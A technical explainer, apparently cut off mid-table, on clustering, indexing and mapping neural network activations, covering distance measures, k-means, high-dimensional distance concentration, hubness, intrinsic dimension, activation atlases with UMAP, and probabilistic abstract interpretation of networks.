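# Clustering and indexing the internal activations of neural networks

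## Activations, clusters and indexes, and why grids fail in many dimensions

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it with weights fixed in training, and produces a new list, called an activation. Anyone who runs the network on their own machine can copy the activations, which are the most direct record of what happens between input and output. But a large language model produces thousands of numbers per word per layer, so even a modest study ends with millions of long lists that a person can't interpret by reading them. Clustering sorts these lists into groups of similar ones, and an index lets researchers look up the lists that resemble a given example.

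Researchers study activations because engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that tests of outward behaviour can miss serious faults, including deception, and that evidence from inside the network might help. They are unsure that current methods are good enough. Researchers have looked inside networks since at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Between 2016 and 2019 many groups trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as a word's syntactic category from the activations. By mid-2024 researchers were fitting sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to models with billions of weights.

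### One vector per token and layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer changes this vector from h to h plus an update, which the layer computes from h and the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector therefore has the same number of entries at every layer. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) point out in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* that this makes layers easier to compare than in older image networks. The number of entries is the dimension of the activation. It is 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model from Google with 42 layers. Running 1,000 tokens through that model and saving the residual stream after every layer produces 42,000 activations, or about 150 million numbers.

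Studies differ widely in how many activations they keep and which ones. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text, to fit each map. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) kept only the last token of each sentence, because only its vector can draw on the whole sentence. A collection of 25 million activations is an ordinary size for this kind of work, and for Gemma-2-9B it fills about 179 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

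People may want to cluster, compress or index such a collection, and in practice they don't always keep these terms distinct. Clustering means finding groups of activations that lie close together, usually so that a person can look at a group and identify what its members share. Compression means storing each activation in fewer bits, for instance by vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the number of the nearest entry in a codebook. Indexing means building a data structure that finds the stored activations nearest to a query without comparing the query with all 25 million, often by approximate nearest-neighbour search, which is faster than exact search but can miss a few neighbours.

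Clustering can do all of this at once. Sorting the activations into 10,000 clusters lets each activation be stored as a 14-bit cluster number instead of 57,344 bits, and a search can check only the few clusters nearest the query. But a clustering that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. For interpretation, the members of a cluster must have something in common that a person can name. For search, it is enough that true neighbours usually end up in the same or adjacent clusters. For compression, every vector must be close to its codebook entry.

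### Distance, and the offset that distorts it

All of these tasks need a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the familiar straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors, square the differences, add them up and take the root. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. It runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way, through 1 for a right angle, to 2 for opposite directions, and it ignores length altogether. For vectors scaled to length one the two measures rank neighbours identically, since the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance.

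Most work on language models compares activations by cosine. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives the usual reason, a working assumption that the properties a model represents correspond to directions in activation space. The cosine also has the practical advantage of ignoring the lengths of activations, which can vary between layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) measured these lengths in three models of about 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) and found that they grow from layer to layer. A Euclidean threshold that suits layer 10 will therefore be far too tight by layer 25.

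Cosine similarity also has a weakness. Activations tend to share a large common component, so they lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. For example, the two-entry activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average before measuring is called centring. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every point by the same amount, but it can change cosine distances greatly.

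How much it matters depends on the model. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between activations from different prompts in Pythia, but only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral. Rumbelow replaces each activation a by (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖, where μ is a centre estimated once from a sample and then frozen. This μ differs slightly from the plain mean. It points along the sample's average direction, and its length is the sample's average projection onto that direction. Freezing μ matters because a collection of code and a collection of novels have different averages, and a query centred with one cannot sensibly be used to search an index built with the other.

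### k-means on six points

The standard clustering method is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and k starting positions called centroids. The algorithm then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centroid and moving every centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it. It stops when no point changes cluster.

Six points in the plane form two groups, with (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the lower left and (8, 8), (9, 8) and (8, 9) at the upper right. A poor start for k = 2 puts both centroids in the lower left group, at (1, 1) and (2, 1). The point (1, 2) is nearer to (1, 1), but all three upper right points are nearer to (2, 1), so the clusters have two and four members. Their means are (1, 1.5) and (6.75, 6.5). The point (2, 1) is now much nearer to the first centroid, so it switches clusters in the next assignment. Averaging again puts the centroids in the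 middle of the two groups, and nothing moves after that.

| Round | Centroids | Cluster sizes after assignment | Sum of squared distances to centroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 2 and 4 | 284 |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) and (6.75, 6.5) | 3 and 3 | 20.7 |
| 3 | (1.33, 1.33) and (8.33, 8.33) | 3 and 3 | 2.7 |

Each step either lowers the sum in the last column or leaves it unchanged, which guarantees that the algorithm stops. But from an unlucky start, k-means can settle on a grouping that no single step improves, even though a different start would lead to a better one. It also returns k clusters whether or not the data contain k groups. K-means can also require a lot of computation. Shafran and colleagues ran it on a random sample of 4 million activations to place up to 32,000 starting centres. In a 4,096-dimensional model, one assignment round at that size takes about 5 × 10^14 multiplications.

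The finished centroids divide the whole plane, including the parts without data, because every location belongs to its nearest centroid. In the example, the border between the two clusters is the line x + y = 9.67, halfway between the centroids. This kind of division is called a Voronoi partition. It works the same way in 3,584 dimensions, where the number of regions still equals the number of representatives. A mean of activations may be a vector that the network never produces, so some methods use exemplars, which are observed activations, as representatives instead.

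Distance to the nearest representative can also serve as a score. A monitor, a program that watches activations while a network runs, may raise a warning when a new activation lies far from every stored representative. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here an unusual input, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three unusual inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unusual input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on the warning threshold, but it therefore does not show how many false alarms a particular threshold will cause, which can be a lot when unusual inputs are rare.

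### Counting the cells of a grid

A grid seems a much simpler way to divide space. Every dimension is cut into intervals, and each combination of intervals is a cell. There is nothing to train, no k to choose and no distance to compute, because an activation's cell is determined by which interval each of its entries falls in. This works very well in two or three dimensions, and maps and geographical databases rely on it.

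A grid fails in 3,584 dimensions, even if it is as coarse as possible. Splitting each dimension into two intervals, such as below and above the median, gives 2^3584 cells, or about 10^1079, for only 25 million activations. The first 25 dimensions alone produce 33.5 million cells, which is already more than the number of activations, and the remaining 3,559 dimensions keep halving cells that are mostly empty.

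Storing only the occupied cells in a hash table, at most 25 million of them, solves the memory problem. But a grid is useful only if similar activations share cells, and in this many dimensions they almost never do. Suppose an activation is disturbed slightly, as a small change of wording might do, and each coordinate stays within its interval with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 3,584 coordinates stay within their intervals, keeping the activation in the same cell, is 0.99^3584, or about 2 in 10^16.

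Searching the adjacent cells as well barely helps. A cell has 3,584 neighbours that differ from it in a single coordinate, few enough to check, but the chance that at most one coordinate crosses a boundary is still under 1 in 10^14. On average about 36 coordinates cross, and some 10^86 cells differ from a given one in exactly 36 coordinates. For even odds of staying in the same cell, each coordinate would have to stay in its interval with probability 0.9998.

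This calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent, but the coordinates of real activations are correlated. If crossings tend to occur together, the chance of no crossing is higher than 2 in 10^16, possibly much higher. The average of 36 crossings does not depend on independence. The effect also appears in real data with far fewer dimensions. In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999), Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues tried to estimate a property of two real data sets by counting occupied grid cells. They had to give up because, after a single cut in each dimension, most of the points were already in cells of their own.

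### When distances stop discriminating

Voronoi partitions avoid the explosion of cells because they use distances to a limited set of representatives. But distances have a high-dimensional problem too, and the paper by Beyer and colleagues is the classic statement of it. Their theorem concerns a sequence of situations numbered m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where m is normally the number of dimensions. For each m there are n data points, with n fixed, drawn independently from some distribution, and a query point chosen independently of them. Write d for the distance from the query to a data point, D_min for the distance to the nearest and D_max for the distance to the farthest. The condition is that, for some constant p > 0,

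Var( d^p / E[d^p] ) → 0 as m → ∞.

In words, the spread of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average size. Then for every ε > 0, however small,

P( D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min ) → 1.

As the number of dimensions grows, the farthest point ends up barely farther away than the nearest. Each of the n rescaled distances has mean 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so each converges to 1. Because n is fixed, their maximum and minimum also converge to 1, and so does the ratio of the two.

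Points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates meet the condition. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of m independent terms, each with mean 1/6 and variance 7/180, so its standard deviation is about 1.18/√m of its mean. At 3,584 dimensions that is 2 per cent, or about 1 per cent for the distance itself. Beyer and colleagues also simulated a million points and found that the farthest was around 10 million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only 4 times as far in 20 dimensions. Correlation between coordinates does not by itself prevent this, since data in which every coordinate depended on the one before behaved almost exactly like the independent case.

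They concluded from this that anyone building an index should compare it with a plain scan through all the data, and this advice still applies. At about 10 dimensions, the scan beat many of the elaborate search trees researchers were then proposing.

A related problem is hubness. For a point x, let N_k(x) be the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, but the distribution can be very uneven. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and measured the skewness of N_5, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and grows as a few points appear in more neighbour lists. With normally distributed coordinates and Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. In high dimensions, some points were near neighbours of a great many others, while many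 points were near neighbours of almost none. In a database of activations, searches would then return the same few entries for many different queries and never return some of the others.

Hubs and concentration often occur together, but they are separate effects. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) compares the vectors that five language models use to turn a final activation into scores for the next token. In three of the five, unwanted hubs appeared even though Euclidean distances did not concentrate. Well-spread distances therefore don't prove that an index is free of hubs, and hubs have to be counted directly. Whether hubs appear also depends on how neighbours and distances are defined. Hubs do not arise when a point's neighbours are all points within a fixed radius, since a point in a crowded area then has more neighbours. In simulations by Radovanović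 and colleagues, cosine distance on normally distributed data produced no skew in neighbour counts, although they did not expect the same of real data.

### Why distances can still work

Some data do not meet the theorem's condition. If all coordinates are copies of one another, the points lie on a line, and adding dimensions does not change their relative distances. Beyer and colleagues generated each point from two random numbers, spread by fixed weights over up to 100 coordinates, and the points kept the contrast of two-dimensional data. Clustered data also keep their contrast if the query falls inside a cluster, because that cluster is clearly nearer than the others, although the choice of the nearest point within it may be close to arbitrary. Durrant and Kabán later proved the converse of the theorem in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, which implies that if the relative spread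 of distances does not vanish, neither does the contrast between near and far. Distances can be useful even when they are concentrated. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) treats each data point as a true position plus noise, and under this model neighbour relations can remain correct even when the noise dominates the distances.

The important number is therefore how many dimensions the data actually use, which is called their intrinsic dimension. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), low intrinsic dimension spares many practical data sets the problems of high dimensionality.

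Common estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions the number of points within a radius r grows like r^d, so the larger d is, the smaller the relative gap between the distances to a point's first and second neighbours. If μ is the ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first, and the density is roughly constant nearby, the chance that μ exceeds a value x is x^(−d). With n points, the TwoNN estimator therefore estimates d as n divided by the sum of log μ over all of them. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), so the second neighbour is typically 41 per cent farther away than the first on a flat sheet (d = 2) and 3.5 per cent farther for d = 20, and it would be 0.02 per cent farther for d = 3,584. MLE and GRIDE apply the same idea to more distant neighbours, which makes them less sensitive to noise at very short range.

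Measured this way, language model activations have a low intrinsic dimension. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) examined six small models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. The highest estimate in any layer after the input was between 19 and 22 by TwoNN and between 23 and 30 by MLE, and it hardly rose as the models got wider. The TwoNN figures are 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions. Baroni and colleagues studied six models of 7 to 14 billion weights, including Gemma-2-9B, and also found values orders of magnitude below the full dimension, with a peak in the middle layers. Joshi and colleagues found a similar rise and fall across the layers of 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions.

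These numbers are too unreliable to settle the matter. Mabrok had only about 1,800 activations per layer, and the estimators are known to come out too low when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer showed that this error grows drastically with the true dimension. They also proved that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, cannot raise the intrinsic dimension. Nearly every layer in common use is such a map, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network measured. The estimates therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. For language models the true dimension is exactly zero, since finite sequences of tokens can produce only a countable set of points.

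This objection matters less for searching activations. Search depends on whether near points are noticeably nearer than others, which is what the estimators measure. Even if an estimate of 20 is wrong about the shape of the underlying surface, neighbour distances can still spread out as they would in 20 dimensions. This reading fits Schulte and Rügamer's explanation of the rise, which is that the distances to the 1st and 64th neighbours grow by similar amounts in early layers, so their ratio shrinks towards one. The peak in the middle layers is then a problem for search, because near neighbours stand out least there. An estimate of 20 is also at the top of the range of 10 to 20 dimensions where Beyer and colleagues thought nearest neighbours could already become unstable.

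An estimate of intrinsic dimension also depends on the texts used. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, first found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. The noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, the order reversed. This happened because activations for the same word lie close together. If the estimator uses fewer neighbours than a word has occurrences, it measures variation among that word's activations. With more neighbours, it measures how the groups of activations for different words are positioned relative to each other. With N activations, n different words and k neighbours, the change begins at n = N/k, as it did in all eight models they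 tried.

This clustering is probably a better reason to trust distances than any single figure for the dimension. Beyer and colleagues exempted clustered data, and Shafran and colleagues build on similar earlier findings that activations group by meaning and vary in only a few ways within each group. For each activation, Osman and colleagues took as many nearest neighbours as there were other occurrences of its word in the sample, and counted how many of them were that word. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B the share was close to 1, even with thousands of different nouns. By the last layers it had dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, which is still hundreds of times what chance would give. The neighbours are meaningful, but in much of the network they are mostly other uses of the same word, which makes them less useful to a researcher looking for topics or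 intentions.

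## The activation atlas: a grid laid over a two-dimensional map

A grid is practical in two dimensions but impractical in hundreds, so one way to use a grid is to reduce the activations to two dimensions first. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) for InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph, so each photograph produces many activations per layer (14 by 14 of them in mixed4c, a layer in the middle). Carter and colleagues fed in a million photographs from the training data and kept the activation for one randomly chosen patch of each, away from the edges, which gave them a million activations of roughly 512 numbers each.

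They then placed the activations on a plane with an algorithm called UMAP, drew a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture for each average. The result is a page of small pictures, with animal heads in one corner, fur and legs below them, and then bare ground, beaches and open water.

### How UMAP makes the map

UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) builds a graph of neighbours in the full space, then arranges that graph on the plane. It is designed to keep neighbours together, but not to preserve distances in general.

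To build the graph, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each activation, usually by approximate search. Write d(i, j) for the distance from activation i to its neighbour j, and ρ for the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The link from i to j gets the weight

exp( −(d(i, j) − ρ) / σ ),

where UMAP chooses σ separately for each activation so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. Suppose k = 4 and the neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The weights must add up to 2, which requires σ = 0.41 and gives weights of 1, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.09. Neighbours at 10, 12, 15 and 20 would get exactly the same weights, with σ ten times larger. UMAP therefore discards most of the information about how crowded a region is. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses UMAP to map tokens, lists this among the method's common faults: *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) warns that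 the map looks about equally dense everywhere even when the data are not.

The link from i to j may have a different weight from the link back. UMAP merges the two weights p and q into a single weight w = p + q − pq. It then looks for positions on the plane that fit these weights. Two points at distance D on the plane have the similarity v = 1 / (1 + a·D^(2b)), where a and b depend on how tightly the user lets points pack. UMAP minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

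w log(w / v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − v)).

The first term penalises linked points that lie far apart, and the second penalises unlinked points that lie close together. In practice the algorithm starts from a rough layout and repeatedly picks a link at random, favouring those with larger weights. It pulls the link's two ends together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points.

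Every pair without a link has w = 0, whether the two points just missed being neighbours or lie at opposite ends of the data set. The gaps between groups of points on a finished map are therefore a poor guide to distances in the original space.

### Cells, pictures and labels

Once the activations lie on a plane, a grid needs relatively few cells to cover them. An 80 by 80 grid has 6,400 cells, so a million activations come to about 156 per cell on average. The atlas averages the activations in each cell using their original 512 numbers, not their positions on the map.

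Each average activation is a list of 512 numbers, which is hard for a person to interpret, so Carter and colleagues turned each one into a picture by feature visualisation. This method starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the activation h they produce moves towards the target v. It usually maximises the dot product h · v, but this can be large even when h points mostly in another direction. With v = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 4) scores 3, while (2, 0) scores only 2 despite pointing in the same direction as v. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. With the cosine squared, (3, 4) scores 1.08 and (2, 0) still scores 2. They also shifted and rotated the image slightly at random during the process to discourage images that work only at one exact alignment.

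Each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports. For every activation, Carter and colleagues multiplied each entry by the rate at which the network's score for a class rises with that entry, added up the products, and then averaged these sums over the cell. This calculation is exact in the last layer before the output, because the scores depend linearly on the activation. In earlier layers it is an approximation, and the labels can be close to arbitrary. For instance, the water cells in mixed4c have labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus" although the pictures show no animals.

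### The baseball and the grey whale

An experiment provides the best evidence that the pictures reflect something real. Carter and colleagues compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One of the shark activations had a picture that looked like a baseball with red stitching, and the class it supported most was "baseball". They proposed that the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

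To test the effect on more than a single photograph, they tried ten such patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The patches switched the answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, and about half the time with the best choice of corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the whale.

This is a good test because it starts from a picture and ends in a prediction that could have failed. Some predictions did fail, or nearly did. Pasting noodles into a frying pan was much less effective at making the network label it a wok. Carter and colleagues tested only one network and warn that many class comparisons reveal no such patch. The experiment also provides very little evidence about UMAP. To compare two classes, they arranged the pictures horizontally by how much each activation favoured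 one class over the other, and used t-SNE, an older relative of UMAP, only for the vertical order. The baseball discovery depended on the pictures and the class labels, and could probably have been made with a quite different layout.

### Samples, averages and settings

An atlas is a poor tool for finding unusual behaviour because it shows only activations that occurred in the sample, and it averages those in each cell. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough for a similar map, but this is reassuring only about common patterns. A pattern that occurs in one patch in 100,000 contributes about ten activations to a sample of a million. If these land in a cell with 150 others, the average hides them.

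Averaging the activations in a cell can also blend unrelated patterns. If a cell holds equal numbers of two patterns at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of only 0.71 with either, and the picture may show a mixture that the network never produces. Carter and colleagues concede that a k-means centroid at least lies near a group of real activations. They tried k-means and other clustering methods but judged the resulting pictures worse. They judged by eye, though, and a picture can be easy to read without being faithful to the activations. They also wanted a map that people could zoom into, which a grid makes easy.

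Grid size matters like bar width in a histogram. Large cells blur distinct patterns together, and no particular size is correct. The UMAP settings matter too. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with a small k on points spread uniformly at random through a cube, the maps showed apparent structure that was only sampling noise.

### How much a flat map distorts

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a map counts as faithful when all neighbours lie closer than some distance r and all other pairs lie at least r apart. An activation can then have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, because a sixth would not fit around it on a plane. The hubs common in high-dimensional data can easily exceed that. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves more generally that, for the overwhelming majority of possible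 neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the map may put non-neighbours somewhat closer than neighbours. But real activations do not have randomly chosen neighbours, so the theorem doesn't show how distorted a particular atlas is.

Biologists have measured the distortion from projection in their own data, where each point is a living cell described by the activity of its genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each point's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, where 1 means no overlap and anything above 0.7 means fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were shared. It was generally higher for larger data sets. They concluded that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

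Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, disagreed, although their figures for exact neighbours were no better. UMAP and t-SNE kept between 15 and 40 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours. But a point's neighbours on the map predicted its cell type correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent for a linear projection. Most of the points that replaced true neighbours on the map were of the same type. The types came from clustering, which could have favoured the maps, but simulated data with known types gave the same result. Lause and colleagues still advise against using the maps for measurement and want every finding checked in the original space.

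If activations behave similarly, a cell of the atlas will usually hold activations of one broad kind, such as fur, and its average will be reasonable, but finer distinctions may disappear. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from InceptionV1 itself. Rathore and colleagues sorted 300,000 activations by length into 70 overlapping ranges, clustered each range in the full space and linked clusters that shared members. In mixed4c, one chain of clusters split into two branches, one for animal legs and one for human faces. On UMAP and t-SNE maps of the same layer, the activations from these branches were scattered everywhere. The researchers picked this split by eye, so it shows that a flat map can lose a real distinction, but not how often.

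### Following clusters in the full space

*HOLE* (Homological Observation of Latent Embeddings; Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids the projection by finding clusters in the original space at every distance scale. It computes the distance between every pair of activations, by default the cosine distance. It then raises a threshold from zero and links any two activations closer than the threshold, so the activations start out separate and end up in one group. On the six points used earlier for k-means, with ordinary distances, two groups of three form at a threshold of 1 and stay separate until 9.2. Separation over such a wide range is evidence of real clusters, and the method finds them without anyone choosing k. The merges are the same as in single-linkage clustering, a much older method. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge this and say the novelty is in how they use and display the merges.

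HOLE was tested on a vision transformer, using 200 photographs from ten classes. To choose a threshold, each grouping was scored on purity, the share of photographs that belong to the majority class of their group, and homogeneity, the share that lie in the largest group of their own class. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 in the early and middle layers, which is the value when every photograph is in its own group, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. Purity was above 0.95 throughout.

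Part of that jump may come from the scoring. The score is 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity, so leaving all 200 photographs ungrouped scores 0.715, higher than a grouping with 0.7 on both measures, which scores 0.7. Middle layers could therefore have some class structure that does not appear at the chosen threshold.

HOLE also detected a change that barely showed in the network's accuracy. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered accuracy only from 96 to 94 per cent, but it lowered homogeneity in layer 10 from 0.71 to 0.61. However, HOLE cannot replace an atlas. It needs class labels to choose its threshold this way, so it is better at checking known categories than at discovering something like the baseball detector. It also compares every pair of activations, which means computing 19,900 distances for 200 photographs and about 5 × 10^11 for the million activations in an atlas.

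### Maps of language models

The activation atlas is now mostly of historical interest. Current maps of language models keep the projection but usually drop the grid and the generated pictures. Feature visualisation is not easy to apply to text, because a token can't change gradually as a pixel can. Researchers instead colour the points by a property they already know. Some maps, such as the one in Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, plot the features of a sparse autoencoder, and others plot the activations themselves.

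The settings still vary widely. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses 300 neighbours to map activations from the model Qwen3 as it does sums. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tries 3 to 12 neighbours and keeps the map with the best trustworthiness, a score that falls when points that were far apart become neighbours on the map. This is better than picking the prettiest map, but the map with the best score can still be inaccurate.

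In LLaMa-7B and GPT-2, the first token's activation vector is far longer than the rest, so a map that uses Euclidean distance can squash all the others into a small area. The post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, from the ICLR conference's blog track, often leaves that token out for this reason.

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses t-SNE to map the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in several languages. The points cluster by language in layers near the input and output and mix in the middle layers, which the paper interprets as a sign that the middle layers represent meaning independently of language. That may well be right, but a two-dimensional map can also mix points that are separate in the full space. Counting how many of each activation's nearest neighbours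 in the full space share its language would be a more direct test.

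## From grid cells to cluster centres in probabilistic network analysis

The activation atlas groups activations so that people can look at them. Some computer scientists instead group a network's inputs to work out how the network behaves on all of them without running it on each one. Running every input is infeasible even for small images, since there are 256^784 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey. One line of this research started with a grid and now uses cluster centres.

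### Running a program on descriptions

The research builds on abstract interpretation, a method from the 1970s for checking ordinary programs. The method replaces a set of possible values with a simpler description and then runs the program on that description. For example, it can describe a number by its sign alone. If x and y are both positive, so is x + y, and this one step covers infinitely many cases. If x is positive and y is negative, the sum could have any sign, so the analysis has to return "unknown".

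Each operation needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that turns a description of its inputs into a description of its outputs. A transformer is sound if its output description covers every value the operation can actually produce. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that chaining sound transformers gives another sound transformer, so it is enough to write one for each kind of layer. A sound analysis can prove that a network is safe, but it may fail to do so for a safe network because the descriptions usually also cover values that never occur.

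Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, used this approach to prove properties of realistic image networks. They described sets of inputs by zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a few line segments along which a point can move independently. One of their small examples is the set of points

(1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃),

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ each run from −1 to 1. These points fill a hexagon centred on (1, 2), which also serves as the example for the cluster method below.

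### Adding probabilities

A sound analysis gives a one-in-a-billion input the same weight as a common one. Probabilistic abstract interpretation instead gives each description a probability and calculates how the probabilities change from layer to layer.

Suppose there are N possible inputs, so that a distribution over them is a list of N probabilities. A matrix A adds up the probabilities of all inputs that share a description. A second matrix G, the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of A, goes the other way. It spreads each description's probability evenly over the inputs it covers, because A has discarded how the probability was really distributed. For a layer f, the abstract transformer is

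f# = A′ f G,

where A′ does for the layer's outputs what A does for its inputs. In words, spread the probability out, apply the layer to every point, and add up again. According to *Probabilistic data flow analysis* (2013), this gives the closest approximation to the layer in the least-squares sense. But it is no longer sound. *Program Synthesis and Linear Operator Semantics* (2014) describes such analyses as "possibly unsafe but maximally precise".

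*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) works through a small example. Two inputs each take a whole number from −3 to 3 with equal probability. Two neurons each add the inputs and apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Described by sign, each input is negative with probability 3/7, zero with probability 1/7 and positive with probability 3/7. The analysis finds the exact output probabilities, 4/7 that both outputs are zero and 3/7 that both are positive.

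It is right because the inputs are spread evenly. If the input were always (3, −1), the sum would always be 2. But the description records only "positive, negative", and G spreads the probability over nine pairs of numbers, three of which have a positive sum. The analysis would then give a positive sum a probability of 1/3, even though it is certain. A sound analysis by signs would return "unknown", which is less informative but true.

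### The grid and its sixteen dimensions

Real-valued inputs make N infinite. Zhang and Wiklicky's grids approximation, presented at a workshop in 2024, solves this by keeping only points at a fixed spacing. At a spacing of 0.01, the hexagon contains 30,301 points. To save computation, they merge points into larger squares and put each square's total probability at its centre. In their example, the layer has to process 49 centres instead of 490,000 points.

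Their only test on a trained network used a classifier of handwritten digits with 887,530 weights and about 89 per cent accuracy. They divided each image into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and made every block either completely dark or completely bright, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 cells. They report that the network tends to treat a bright top left corner as a feature of a 3 and a bright bottom right corner as a feature of a 2 or a 9.

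This is weak evidence. Zhang and Wiklicky give no measure of error, and a chequered image of 16 blocks does not look like a digit, so the pattern may not hold for real handwriting. The grid also covered only the input images, not the activations of the intermediate layers. It could not be much finer, because even blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, which are still too coarse to show a digit clearly, would need 2^49 cells, or about 560 trillion. Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledge that most of their examples have few dimensions, while networks usually have many.

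### Centres with probabilities

In March 2026 they proposed replacing the cells with clusters. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, divide the data into K clusters, for instance with k-means, and keep only the mean μ_k and total probability p_k of each. The abstraction is

A({xᵢ in cluster k}) = μ_k, with p_k = the sum of pᵢ over the cluster,

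and the abstract transformer applies the layer to each centre:

f#(μ_k) = f(μ_k), with p_k unchanged.

They call the grid a special case of clustering, in which the borders between clusters are fixed in advance. The one real difference is that a grid puts the probability at the middle of the cell, wherever the data are. If all the values in a cell from 0 to 1 lie near 0.9, the grid treats them as 0.5, while the cluster centre is near 0.9.

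The example uses the hexagon, with probability spread evenly over it, and K = 2. The centres are (11/18, 29/18) and (25/18, 43/18), each with probability 1/2. The layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), so the new first coordinate is twice the old first minus the old second, and the second coordinate stays the same. For the first centre, the new first coordinate is 2 × 11/18 − 29/18 = −7/18.

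| Centre before the layer | Centre after the layer | Probability |
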